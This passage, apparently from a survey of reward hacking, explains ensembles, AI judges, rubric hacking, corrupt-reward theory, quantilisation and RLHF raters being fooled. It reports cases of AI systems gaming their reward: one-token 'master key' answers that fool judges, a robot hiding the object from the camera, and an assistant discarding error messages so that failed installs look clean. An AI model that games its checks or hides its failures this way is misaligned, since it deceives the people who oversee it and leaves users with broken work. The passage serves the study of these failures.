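Such penalties contain no information about which high-scoring answers are mistakes. For pass-or-fail rewards, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that such a penalty cannot guarantee fewer wrongly accepted answers without also losing correct ones.

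### Ensembles that share their mistakes

Another remedy is to train several reward models and combine their scores, for example by taking the average or the lowest. If one model overrates an answer by accident, the others' lower scores should offset the error. Coste and colleagues reported in 2024 that such *ensembles* help reduce overoptimisation, and *RubricArmor* (2026) lists them among the common remedies.

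How much an ensemble helps depends on how its members differ. Developers *pretrain* a language model on a large body of text, then *fine-tune* it on a smaller set of examples, such as human comparisons. A number called the seed controls the randomness in each stage. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) compared ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds with ensembles whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. Both did better than a single reward model, and the ensembles with different pretraining seeds generalised better. Neither eliminated reward hacking, and some kinds survived because every member made similar errors.

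One likely reason is that pretraining determines most of what a network can detect in a text, such as its length, its tone or whether it contains a list. Fine-tuning mainly teaches the network how much weight to give these features, and many different weightings can predict the raters' choices equally well. Two copies of the same pretrained network start out identical, so they tend to learn similar weightings. They may then give nearly the same score to a strange answer, even though their training gave neither of them a basis for scoring it.

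The arithmetic of averaging shows how much this matters. Suppose each member's error has variance s² and any two members' errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error across m members is

s² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/m).

Averaging five members reduces the variance to a fifth if their errors are independent, but only to 0.68 if the errors have a correlation of 0.6. At that correlation, adding more members can't bring it below 0.6. Taking the lowest score has the same weakness. If five members overrate a padded answer by between 0.9 and 1.1 points, the lowest score is still at least 0.9 points too high. Optimisation makes this worse because it favours answers that all the members overrate over those on which they disagree.

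Pretraining the ensemble's members separately removes only one cause of the errors they share. Members that learn from the same comparisons will still pick up the raters' habits, such as a preference for longer answers.

Pretraining several networks takes a lot of compute, so developers have looked for ensembles that need less. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes some that attach several small scoring layers to one shared network, and others that give each member its own small set of adjustments inside the network. In a comparison it cites, the second kind was more effective against reward hacking. This fits the explanation above, since members that share everything except a final layer have little room to differ.

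### AI judges and rubrics

A developer can also skip the comparisons and have a general-purpose language model grade the answers. This *AI judge* receives the question, the answer and some instructions, and returns a verdict. AI judges allow training on open-ended tasks such as medical advice, where no simple test can check the answer.

Some judges have accepted answers with almost no content. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested ten of these answers, called "master keys", on a range of models. GPT-4o wrongly passed an answer containing only punctuation, such as a single colon, in up to 35 percent of cases. Claude 4 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 were also vulnerable, while specialised reward models resisted better but still made errors. The researchers then trained judges that almost never accepted any of the ten. Those judges may still have other weak points that a policy could find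 during training.

Many developers now give the judge a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria for each question. The judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share that the answer meets. This makes the score easier to inspect, but it still depends on the judge. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines hacking as training that increases the bias in the judge's score.

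Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured this on medical and scientific questions. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three frontier models, not used in training, graded the same answers by the same rubrics. At regular checkpoints, the researchers counted the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met but all three panel members rejected.

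With the weak judge, that share rose during training from 39 to 65 percent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 percent on scientific ones. The training reward climbed steeply, while the panel's scores improved much less and then levelled off. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15 and 28 percent and did not trend upward. These figures may understate the problem, since they count only unanimous rejections and all three judges can make the same error. On a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, whereas the policy trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end.

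The judges sometimes accepted an answer that met only one of a criterion's two requirements. They also gave credit for claims that the answer only implied, or for a general mention of the right topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. Replacing one judge with another may therefore reduce the number of errors without changing where they occur, much as with ensemble members.

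Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no second judge. They gave the policy the rubric, sampled its answers, and measured how likely the same policy would have been to give those answers without the rubric. Under the weak judge, this likelihood stopped rising at about the time the panel's scores peaked, while the training reward kept rising. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does use a second judge, and measures hacking by how much the gap between the two judges' scores widens, since a constant gap may only mean that one judge is stricter.

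Training with an AI judge does not always cause harm. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained small models to explain why an access-control policy had allowed or blocked a request. A program could work out exactly which features of the request had mattered, so every explanation could be given its true reward. A model trained with an AI judge did about as well as one trained on the true reward, because the judge's errors mostly didn't change how the explanations ranked. Harm came from a simpler proxy, which checked whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision but ignored unnecessary ones. The model learned to cite nearly every feature, and its proxy reward reached 0.94 while its true reward fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Before training, a test on prepared explanations had shown that this proxy scored the worse of two explanations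 higher in about a fifth of cases. However, the task is narrow, and the amount of harm varied between repeated runs.

A better judge cannot correct a rubric that leaves something out. When Mahmoud and colleagues used the stronger judge, strong judges with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred the original model's. The trained model had improved mostly on completeness and on criteria that reward mentioning something, but its answers became less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The panel's judges all used the same rubric, so adding more of them would not have revealed the decline.

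## A robot with a faulty reward sensor, and the theory of corrupt rewards

A second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. In 2017, Everitt and colleagues worked out more generally when a learner can recover from wrong rewards without knowing which ones are wrong. One of their examples is a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and gives the maximum reward. A robot that learns only from this sensor will learn to stand in the shower.

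### Two rewards for every state

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning problem as a *Markov decision process*, or MDP, which combines the states, actions and rewards with the chance that each action leads from one state to another. Everitt and colleagues add a *corruption function*, C, and call the result a *corrupt reward MDP*. If R(s) is the true reward of state s, a number between 0 and 1, the learner observes

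observed reward = C_s(R(s)).

C_s leaves the reward unchanged in most rooms of the house but turns every reward into 1 in the shower. A state is *corrupt* if C_s can change the reward there. The same notation covers the boat race, where C raises the reward along the loop in the lagoon, and wireheading, where C raises it in any state where the agent controls its own reward channel. The learner always observes its current state, but it isn't given R or C.

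A policy's *regret* is how much less true reward it earns than the best policy that someone who knew R and C could choose for the same world. Suppose the best policy earns a true reward of 0.7 per step by baking in the kitchen. If the robot instead stands in the shower for 1,000 steps at a true reward of 0, its regret is 700. The robot doesn't know which world it is in, so Everitt and colleagues judge it by its *worst-case regret*, the largest regret it would have in any world it might face.

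### Every world has a mirror image

If nothing limits what R and C might be, every policy has a worst-case regret at least half that of the worst possible policy. Everitt and colleagues prove this result, which they call a *no-free-lunch theorem*, by pairing each world with a mirror image.

The mirror image of a world replaces each true reward with one minus that reward. Its corruption function turns the reward back before applying the old corruption:

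R⁻(s) = 1 − R(s)

C⁻_s(x) = C_s(1 − x)

In the mirror world, the learner therefore observes C_s(1 − (1 − R(s))), which equals C_s(R(s)). Every reading is the same in both worlds, so any policy behaves identically.

Let G be the total true reward that the policy earns in the original world over t steps. In the mirror world it earns t − G, because the two rewards for each step add up to 1. Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any policy could earn in the original world. The best possible total in the mirror world is then t − m, and the two regrets are

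original world: M − G

mirror world: (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m.

The two regrets add up to M − m whatever the policy does, so at least one is half of M − m or more. The largest value of M − m across all worlds is the most regret any policy could suffer, so choosing the world with that value proves the theorem.

Suppose the robot's sensor reads 1 in the shower and 0.7 in the kitchen, and two worlds could produce these readings. In the first, the kitchen reading is right and the shower is worth 0. In the second, the shower is worth 1 and the kitchen 0.3, but the sensor inverts the kitchen's reward, reporting 0.3 as 0.7. If the robot spends a fraction p of its time in the shower, it loses an average of 0.7p per step in the first world and 0.7(1 − p) in the second, compared with always staying in the better room. Splitting its time equally loses 0.35 per step in either world, which is the smallest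 possible worst-case loss.

Everitt and colleagues don't find the theorem surprising, since reward readings carry no information about the true reward if they could be corrupted in any way at all. The theorem is useful because it shows that anyone who proposes a solution has to state what they assume about the errors.

More time doesn't help either, because the theorem holds for any number of steps. It would help if errors occurred at random. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) assumes that an adversary can replace a reading with any number, but gets the chance to do so only with a fixed probability below one half, independently at each step. If the kitchen's true reward is always 0.7, more than half of the readings there will eventually be 0.7, so their median will be correct. But the robot's sensor fails on every visit to the shower, so the median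 of its readings there will still be wrong.

### Limits on the corruption

Everitt and colleagues therefore limit where errors can occur. They assume that the designers have made certain states safe, such as a laboratory where they have checked the sensor, and that at most q of the other, *risky* states are corrupt. A small q rules out the mirror image of a house whose sensors mostly work, because nearly every sensor there gives inverted readings.

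The assumption that each reading is nearly right, say within 0.1 of the true reward, fails in all of the paper's examples. For instance, the sensor reads 1 in the shower, where the true reward may be 0.

The theory also assumes an easy environment, so that failure can't be blamed on bad luck. The robot can get from any state to any other, and it can stay wherever it likes. Good states are also common. For any number δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of the risky states has a true reward below δ, so at least half of them have a true reward of 0.5 or more. Without this condition, the only good state might be a corrupt one with an observed reward of 0, and nobody could expect the robot to find it.

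### Reward as evidence

An ordinary reinforcement learner fails even in an easy environment because it tries to maximise its readings. A more careful design would treat the readings as evidence about the true reward. A *Bayesian* agent of this kind starts with a probability for each possible world, updates these probabilities as readings come in, and then chooses the policy with the highest expected true reward. It gains nothing from a high reading that it believes to be false, so one might expect it to stay out of the shower.

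Everitt and colleagues prove that this agent can still do almost as badly as possible. In an example with ten risky rooms, the readings are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and at most two of them are wrong. After visiting every room, the agent settles in the one it thinks is best, perhaps the one that reads 1. But the readings would be the same if that room were really worth 0.1 and the room that reads 0.1 were really worth 1. Only two readings would be wrong, and good rooms would be just as common. The agent cannot tell these two cases apart, so in the second case it stays there and loses 0.9 per step. With n risky rooms, the loss per step is 1 − 1/n.

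Distrusting the highest reading doesn't solve the problem. If the agent prefers the room that reads 0.8, there is a possible world in which that room is the bad one. The argument applies whenever the agent ends up with a single favourite room, which happens for almost any choice of starting probabilities.

This result concerns the worst case. If the agent's starting probabilities matched how often each kind of world occurs, no policy would earn more true reward on average than the agent's, so a designer who knows how sensors usually fail can still gain from a Bayesian agent. The theorem applies when the designer lacks that knowledge, and the agent's preference for one reading over another is then only a guess.

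### Learning about the shower from the kitchen

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot learns about the shower's reward only while it is in the shower. If its sensor is faulty there, it has no other reading that could reveal the error. Everitt and colleagues call such states *self-observing*.

The proposed remedy is *decoupled feedback*, meaning feedback about a state other than the one the learner is in. At each step, the robot receives a report on a randomly chosen state. The report may be blank if the robot can't observe that state from where it is. For example, a person in the kitchen might tell the robot what showering is worth. The robot's location determines whether the report is wrong, so a short circuit in the shower corrupts reports the robot receives there but not those it receives in the kitchen. As before, some locations may be safe, and at most q of the others are corrupt.

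Everitt and colleagues prove that the robot can learn every state's true reward if, for each state, it can observe that reward

- from at least one safe state, or
- from more than 2q states.

The first condition works because a report received in a safe state is always right. For the second, suppose the robot has reports on the shower from 2q + 1 places. At most q of these are wrong, so at least q + 1 are right and agree, which makes the majority correct.

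The smallest example has two states, a shower and a kitchen, and rewards of 0 or 1. Suppose q = 1, meaning that at most one state is corrupt, and the robot is told in both places that the shower is worth 0 and the kitchen 1. If either value were false, both places would have to be corrupt, so the robot can be sure that the reports are true.

An ordinary reinforcement learner in the same house would read 0 in the shower and 1 in the kitchen. At most one of these readings could be wrong, so the learner could rule out the case in which the shower is worth 1 and the kitchen 0. It could not tell whether both rooms are worth 0, both are worth 1, or the readings are right.

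The example works even though the robot has reports from only two places, which is not more than 2q, because the two sets of reports agree. Any q + 1 matching reports must include at least one from an uncorrupted place, so they must be true. If the reports from the shower had contradicted those from the kitchen, the robot couldn't have told which to believe without a third place. Having more than 2q places guarantees that the robot can identify the true reward, whichever reports are wrong.

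A learner can sometimes manage with fewer reports. With q = 1, once the other reports have outvoted one place about any room, that place must be the corrupt one, so the robot can ignore it and trust a single report from anywhere else. Everitt and colleagues mention that excluding corrupt states this way slightly weakens the conditions, but they don't work out by how much.

Under either condition, the Bayesian agent that failed before succeeds, and its average regret shrinks to zero over time. In the proof, the robot moves at random until it has received every report from every place. For a grid of 25 squares with five actions, the upper limit on the expected time this takes is about 8 × 10¹⁶ steps. A sensible search would be much quicker, but the theorem holds even with a random one.

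### Four ways to learn what people want

Everitt and colleagues use these conditions to compare four existing methods. Ordinary reinforcement learning meets the conditions only when every state is safe or q is zero, and in both cases there is no corruption.

In *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, or CIRL, a person who knows the true reward acts alongside the robot, and the robot infers the reward from what the person does. If she walks from the hall to the kitchen, the robot infers that the kitchen is probably worth more to her than the hall. AI safety researchers had debated informally whether corrupt signals could mislead such a robot. Some argued that they couldn't, because the robot uses its observations only as evidence and has no incentive to distort them. Others thought it was as vulnerable as any reinforcement learner.

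The robot may not meet the theorem's condition of observing each state from more than 2q others, because the person's actions mostly tell it about places that she could soon reach from where they both are. Everitt and colleagues construct a two-room case in which this misleads the robot. In the second room, the robot always sees the person take the action that normally helps her to stay there. One explanation is that she likes the room but manages to stay only half the time. The other is that the robot misperceives her in this room, and she is actually trying to leave but succeeds only half the time. Both explanations predict the same movements, and in the first room her actions have no effect that could tell the robot what she prefers. If the robot assumes that a misperception is less likely, it will settle permanently in the wrong room.

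They had to work harder to build this example than the one for ordinary reinforcement learning, and they accept that CIRL may be less vulnerable. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) judges human actions to be a much safer source of data than rewards, but warns that CIRL can still fail in worrying ways.

Another method is to learn values from stories, such as news reports, novels and fairy tales. The robot could hear a story almost anywhere, and the story could describe any state, so Everitt and colleagues think this method can realistically satisfy the 2q condition. They imagine a corrupt place where the robot hears only stories about its own greatness, but it would hear other stories elsewhere.

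In the version of *semi-supervised reinforcement learning* that Everitt and colleagues consider, the robot occasionally receives a careful human evaluation of a situation. If it receives these evaluations back in the laboratory, where the designers have checked the equipment, the setup satisfies the safe-state condition. Everitt and colleagues conclude that stories and careful evaluations can each overcome sensor faults under reasonably realistic assumptions, and that combining several sources is probably safest. They compare this to the way people learn values from pleasure and pain, watching others, stories and their parents' judgements.

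How the designers choose what to audit also matters. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) studies how to find the best of several options using cheap scores and some human audits. It proves that the scores alone can be useless for this if their bias differs between options, much as in the robot's house. It also proves that if the cheap score determines which cases people check, and they simply average the results, the answer can remain wrong however many audits they do.

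Suppose half of a system's answers have a high proxy score and a true value of 0.9, and the other half have a low proxy score and a true value of 0.3. The average true value is 0.6. If people audit 10 percent of the high scorers and 50 percent of the low scorers, the audited answers will average only 0.4. Weighting each audited answer by one divided by its chance of being audited (10 for high scorers, 2 for low scorers) brings the average back to 0.6.

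### One verified record

These theorems assume that the learner makes full use of its evidence. Nik Khah (2026), in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, tested whether language models do. The test is a game with two buttons, one of which gives a point. A scorekeeper reports what each press earned, and for four rounds the reports are accurate. After that, the reports may reverse, either because the buttons have swapped values or because the scorekeeper has started to report the opposite of every result. Nik Khah made the text of the two cases identical, so a model cannot tell from it which has happened.

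The prompt then includes one *verified record*, which gives the real result of a single round beside the result the scorekeeper reported. Under the rules, a scorekeeper who starts lying never stops, so this one record is enough. If the two results match, the scorekeeper is honest. The model must answer with one letter, without writing out any reasoning.

Three models, with 32 to 72 billion parameters, correctly identified a lying scorekeeper in 93 to 100 percent of cases. They were much less accurate when the scorekeeper was honest. When the reports had never reversed and matched the record, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model still misclassified the scorekeeper as lying 38 percent of the time, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model did so 26 percent of the time. When the buttons really had swapped, these error rates rose to 58 and 48 percent.

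Nik Khah relies mainly on the 38 percent, because the other three figures are doubtful under rules fixed before the experiment. For example, when the buttons had swapped, both models made too many mistakes even on prompts that stated the answer. When the prompt stated the answer and the buttons had not swapped, the Qwen model was always right, so it had understood the question and its 38 percent error came from using the record badly. Irrelevant details also affected the results. Both Qwen models did worse when the record concerned the sixth round instead of the fifth, while Llama's accuracy depended more on which letter stood for "honest".

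These were older models answering in a single step, and a model that can reason at length might do much better. But the result suggests a problem that the theory leaves out. A learner that wrongly distrusts honest reporters discards the reports it needs to outvote the corrupt ones.

### Choosing at random among the best

Sometimes the robot's only information is its own readings. Everitt and colleagues suggest that it should then choose at random among the high readings instead of looking for the highest.

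The idea comes from Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research organisation. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her proposal, which she called *quantilisation*. A designer starts with a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. A 0.1-quantiliser ranks these actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top tenth. Any action is then at most ten times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so the expected unforeseen harm is also at most ten times as high.

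A quantiliser caps how much more likely any one action can become, which is a stricter limit than the KL penalty used in training language models. In the earlier example, the policy that exploited rare, hugely overrated answers made some of them about ten million times as likely, whereas a 0.1-quantiliser can make an action at most ten times as likely. The guarantee still depends on the quality of the base distribution, and MIRI's post warns that quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. This may be because the caps multiply. If an agent makes 20 separate choices, each with a tenfold cap, a sequence of actions could become 10²⁰ times as likely.

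The version for corrupt rewards is simpler. The robot visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least δ, chooses one at random and stays there. To see how well this works, let N be the total number of states and assume that good states are common, as before. At least (1 − δ)N states will then pass the threshold, and at most q of those are corrupt. In the worst case, the corrupt ones are worth nothing, so the expected true reward per step is at least

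δ × (1 − q ÷ ((1 − δ)N)).

Raising δ makes an honest state on the list more valuable, but it also shortens the list and makes a corrupt pick more likely. The best compromise is δ = 1 − √(q/N), which gives

average regret ≤ 1 − (1 − √(q/N))².

If 0.1 percent of the states are corrupt, the threshold is about 0.97 and the average regret is at most about 0.06. In a house with 1,000 states, at least 32 states pass and at most one of them is corrupt. The bound on average regret rises to 0.19 if 1 percent of the states are corrupt and to 0.53 if 10 percent are.

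Choosing at random helps because a learner that seeks the highest reading goes straight to the fault, while a random choice usually misses it. It would not help if faults were scattered at random.

It also matters what the robot randomises over. If there are two states, one of them corrupt, and 99 of the 100 available actions lead to the corrupt one, a robot that sometimes picks a random action will nearly always end up there, whereas one that picks a random state has an even chance of avoiding it. Robots that have to keep moving face the same difficulty, because many routes may get their reward from the same corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues describe a general quantiliser that randomises between policies with separate sources of reward, but they say it needs too much data and computation to be practical.

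### The quantiliser on a small grid

They tested the simple version on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9, and the empty tiles were worth 0.1. They compared the quantiliser with *Q-learning*, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run reward of each action and usually takes the best, and with a *softmax* version that chooses actions more randomly. The average true reward per step, over 100 runs of a million steps each, was:

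| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax | Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | Quantiliser, δ = 0.5 | Quantiliser, δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.035 | 0.378 | 0.133 | 0.049 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.074 | 0.594 | 0.621 | 0.504 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.111 | 0.738 | 0.666 | 0.765 |

Q-learning found the corrupt tile and stayed there. With one goal tile, its observed reward was 0.923, but its true reward was 0.009. The quantiliser did far better with two or four goals. With four goals, one fifth of the tiles that pass the threshold are corrupt, so choosing randomly among them should earn an average true reward of 0.72, close to the experimental result.

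With one goal, the quantiliser did badly. Good tiles were now no more common than corrupt ones, so the assumption behind the bound failed. But the quantiliser also did worse than its definition predicts. At each of the three thresholds, only the goal and the corrupt tile pass, so an even choice between them should earn 0.45 on average. Over 100 runs, an average as low as 0.133 or 0.049 can't plausibly be bad luck, so the program that Everitt and colleagues ran can't have been choosing evenly. They don't explain why. The shorter conference version gives only the four-goal results and refers readers to the full report for the rest.

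The runs also differed more than the averages show. The quantiliser picks one tile and stays there, so each robot either does well or spends the rest of the run on the corrupt tile. With four goals, about one in five robots should end up on the corrupt tile.

Everitt and colleagues speculate that a quantiliser would do well in the boat race. However, they treat the boat's 20 percent lead over human players as if it were a lead over winning strategies, so it is unclear how many winning strategies would pass the quantiliser's threshold.

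Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examined Taylor's original version with human demonstrations as the base distribution. Suppose the proxy never understates the true reward, and overstates that of the demonstrations by at most k on average. A quantiliser that imitates the top fraction q of demonstrations (here q is not a number of corrupt states) then has

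true reward ≥ proxy reward − k/q.

If k is 0.1, imitating the top tenth could lower the true reward by up to 1, so it is only certain to help if the proxy reward rises by more than 1. No other strategy has a better guarantee in this setting. If the proxy can also understate the true reward, the quantiliser loses this advantage, and either plain imitation or plain optimisation has the best guarantee.

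Carey tested the method on three simulated tasks and found that quantilisers earned more true reward than reinforcement learners in all of them. They beat plain imitation in only one, a task with a hopping robot where the proxy rewarded leaning forward. In that task, imitating the top 1 percent of demonstrations worked much better than imitating them all. Quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including a pinball game, which was the only task where the guarantee applied.

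Work on robots controlled by large neural networks has used a similar idea. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies best-of-n sampling to 75 candidate actions, but spreads the choice over several high scorers instead of always taking the top one. The better settings raised the rate of safely completed tasks by 8 or 9 percentage points, from 43.8 percent without any selection. Spreading the choice too widely lost most of that gain, and the paper calls the method a modest mitigation.

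### Spikes in a smooth reward

A robot with only its own readings may also know something about what true rewards look like. Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, assume that the true reward changes gradually from one state to the next, while corrupt readings stick out as spikes. The designer supplies a distance d between states, and no two true rewards may differ by more than the distance between their states:

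|R(x) − R(y)| ≤ d(x, y).

If the readings at two states break this rule, the states conflict, and at least one of the readings is wrong. The algorithm sorts the states from most conflicts to fewest, then goes down the list and marks each state as corrupt until it reaches one that doesn't conflict with any unmarked state. Mancuso and colleagues prove that this finds exactly the corrupt states, provided that every corrupt state has more conflicts with correct states than any correct state has in total.

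The test grid has 25 tiles, with the goal in one corner worth 10 and rewards falling to 6 at the far edges. Two other corners are worth 6 but read 11. Their neighbours, only one step away, read 6 or 7 and so conflict with them. Across all pairs of tiles, each corrupt corner conflicts with eight tiles, and no correct tile conflicts with more than two. Once the algorithm has marked both corners, no conflicts remain.

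The learner then replaces each corrupt reading with the lowest value that the correct readings allow. For a corner next to a tile worth 7, that is 7 − 1 = 6, which in this case is also the true value. Mancuso and colleagues prove that a learner trained on these values finds an optimal policy, as long as at least one optimal policy avoids every corrupt state.

An ordinary reinforcement learner on this grid went straight to a corrupt corner. Its observed reward was 73 per episode and its true reward 48. A learner using the algorithm had an observed and true reward of 64, the same as a learner that could see the true reward, but it needed 1.8 times as many episodes. The method also worked on a second grid where the best route had to cross corrupt tiles, even though this breaks the assumption behind the proof.

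This approach needs no second reporter, but the designer has to know how quickly true rewards can change. If steam affected the sensor a little in the hall, more in the bathroom and most in the shower, the corrupt readings might change as gradually as correct ones, and the algorithm would not detect them. It could also mistake a real jump in reward for a fault, such as when a perfect cake burns within a minute.

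### What the model leaves out

Everitt and colleagues assume that the robot's position sensor is always accurate. If the steam also affected that sensor, the robot might attribute reward readings from the shower to the kitchen. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) partly relaxes this assumption by letting an adversary replace the learner's observation of the next state as well as its reward. Each kind of error again occurs at random with a probability below one half, so the model doesn't cover a position sensor that always fails in the same room.

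The corruption function also stays fixed, which excludes a robot whose actions change how its feedback works. The proofs rely on a finite number of states that the robot can visit one by one. A real house has too many states for that, so a robot there would have to generalise from familiar rooms to new ones.

Decoupled feedback doesn't correct a mistake that all the reports share. Suppose the owner never looks under the rug and tells the robot that the living room is clean. She will repeat this in the kitchen, the hall and the laboratory, and the robot's equipment will transmit her words perfectly each time. Hearing it in more places adds no evidence, and a safe state doesn't help because the sensor isn't at fault. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the impossibility result then applies again, because the robot can't distinguish a world without corruption from one in which every report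 is wrong in the same way. They suggest that human errors probably need different assumptions.

The robot can't work out q from its reports either. If it assumes that at most one of three places is corrupt, but two are and both give the same false report, it will accept that report and reject the only correct one.

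## Human raters who are fooled or flattered

A robot that people judge by video can win approval by blocking the camera's view. OpenAI and DeepMind used human raters to train a simulated robot to grasp objects. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the robot put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the training method, a simple form of RLHF in which people compared video clips of one or two seconds. Raters typically took three to five seconds per comparison and judged less than 1 percent of what the learner did. The method often worked well. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took one person less than an hour. Backflips are easy to recognise but hard to describe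 in a formula.

Christiano and colleagues allowed for mistakes by raters by assuming, in their reward model, a 10 percent chance that a rater had chosen at random. That assumption accounts for carelessness, but not for a camera angle that misleads every rater in the same way.

Collecting new comparisons during training would not have corrected this error either, because raters would have approved of the robot's fake grasps again. It did solve a problem in the video game Pong, where a reward model trained only on early comparisons sometimes produced endless rallies because the learner avoided losing points but didn't try to score. With comparisons collected throughout training, raters could see the rallies and mark them down.

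A robot can learn such a trick without intending to deceive anyone or knowing what a camera is. Suppose that early in training one attempt in 1,000 ends in a real grasp, while one in 100 blocks the camera in a way that looks like a grasp. If raters approve of both, ten out of every eleven approvals go to the fake grasp, and training makes it more common. Any behaviour that raters mistake for success gets the same reward as success, and the fake is often easier to find by chance.

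### Raters who see only the log

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse raters who see only part of what happened. In their main example, an AI assistant installs software on a user's computer, and the rater sees only a log of the results. When the log fits more than one possible course of events, the rater scores it by the average true reward of those possibilities, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. She is otherwise an ideal rater, who chooses between logs according to the Bradley–Terry formula.

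The assistant has to install a package called CUDA. It can log any errors, or it can add a short instruction that discards error messages. If it discards them and the installation fails, the log doesn't mention CUDA, just as if the assistant had never tried to install it.

In a simple numerical version of this example, the installation succeeds half the time. Compared with not trying, a success is worth 10, a failure is worth −5, and a failure that the assistant hides is worth −6. Trying is therefore worth an average of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 if the assistant logs errors, and 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 2 if it hides them.

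Now suppose the rater thinks that a log that doesn't mention CUDA has a 50 percent chance of hiding a failure. She scores this log at 0.5 × (−6) + 0.5 × 0 = −3, which is better than the −5 she gives to a failure she can see. Hiding errors therefore appears to earn 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 3 = 3.5, and training favours it.

| Policy | True reward | Apparent reward, 50% suspicion | Apparent reward, 90% suspicion |
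|---|---|---|---|
| Install and log errors | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 2.0 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Don't try | 0 | −3.0 | −5.4 |

A more suspicious rater removes the incentive to hide failures. The switch comes when she thinks there is a 5/6 chance (about 83 percent) that a silent log conceals a failure. If the extra penalty for hiding a failure is r instead of 1, the threshold is 5/(5 + r). Lang and colleagues trained simulated assistants on this task, and their behaviour switched exactly where the formula predicts.

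The rater misjudges the assistant because she doesn't become more suspicious as it hides more of its errors. Once it hides all of them, every silent log comes from a failure, but she still thinks only half do. If she knew the assistant's policy and reasoned perfectly, her scores would be right on average, even if she saw no more than she does now.

Lang and colleagues define two kinds of failure. For each run, the *overestimation error* is the amount by which the apparent reward exceeds the true reward, or zero if it doesn't. The *underestimation error* is the amount by which it falls short. Averaged over a policy's runs,

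apparent reward = true reward + overestimation − underestimation.

A policy shows *deceptive inflation* relative to a reference policy if its overestimation error and apparent reward are both higher. Hiding errors is an example, because it raises the overestimation error from 0 to 1.5. A policy shows *overjustification* if it has a lower underestimation error but a lower true reward than the reference policy. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting going over last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

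A second package, NumPy, shows how overjustification arises. Its installer is silent when it succeeds, unless the assistant asks for a long log that the rater would prefer not to read. Suppose a success is worth 5, or 4 with the long log, a failure is worth −1, and half of all attempts succeed. Installing quietly then has an average true reward of 2, compared with 1.5 for installing with the long log. If the rater thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that silence means success, she scores a silent log at 0.5. Installing quietly then appears to earn −0.25 on average, so the assistant learns to produce the long log. If she is 90 percent sure that silence means success, she scores a silent log at 4.5. Skipping the installation also leaves a silent log, so it appears to earn more than any real attempt does on average, and the assistant learns not to install NumPy at all.

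These two failures are the only ones possible when events fully determine what the rater sees. Suppose the trained policy has the highest apparent reward, and the truly best policy has less apparent reward but more true reward. By the equation above, overestimation minus underestimation must be larger for the trained policy than for the best one. So the trained policy has either higher overestimation, which is deceptive inflation, or lower underestimation, which is overjustification, or both.

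### Wrong answers that pass inspection

Even a rater who can see everything may lack the time to check it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people judge answers under a time limit and looked for misleading behaviour in the models that nobody had intended to train.

In a reading task, a model with 7 billion parameters chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argued for its choice. The raters were 35 experienced English readers, most of whom said they were teachers, writers, editors or college students. They could see the passage but had only three minutes to decide, far too little time to read it all. In a programming task, another 7-billion-parameter model wrote Python programs, and ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge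 each one. They could run the programs and write their own tests, and they earned more money for correct judgements.

Wen and colleagues trained each model by reinforcement learning, with a reward that approximated human judgement. They trained the reading model twice, once with a reward model built from judgements of similar arguments and once with one built from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. Raters in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so they rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark. This reward matched raters' judgements almost as closely as those judgements matched each other, with a correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.63.

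The raters then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved, before → after | All judgements that were wrong, before → after | Rise in approval (percentage points) |
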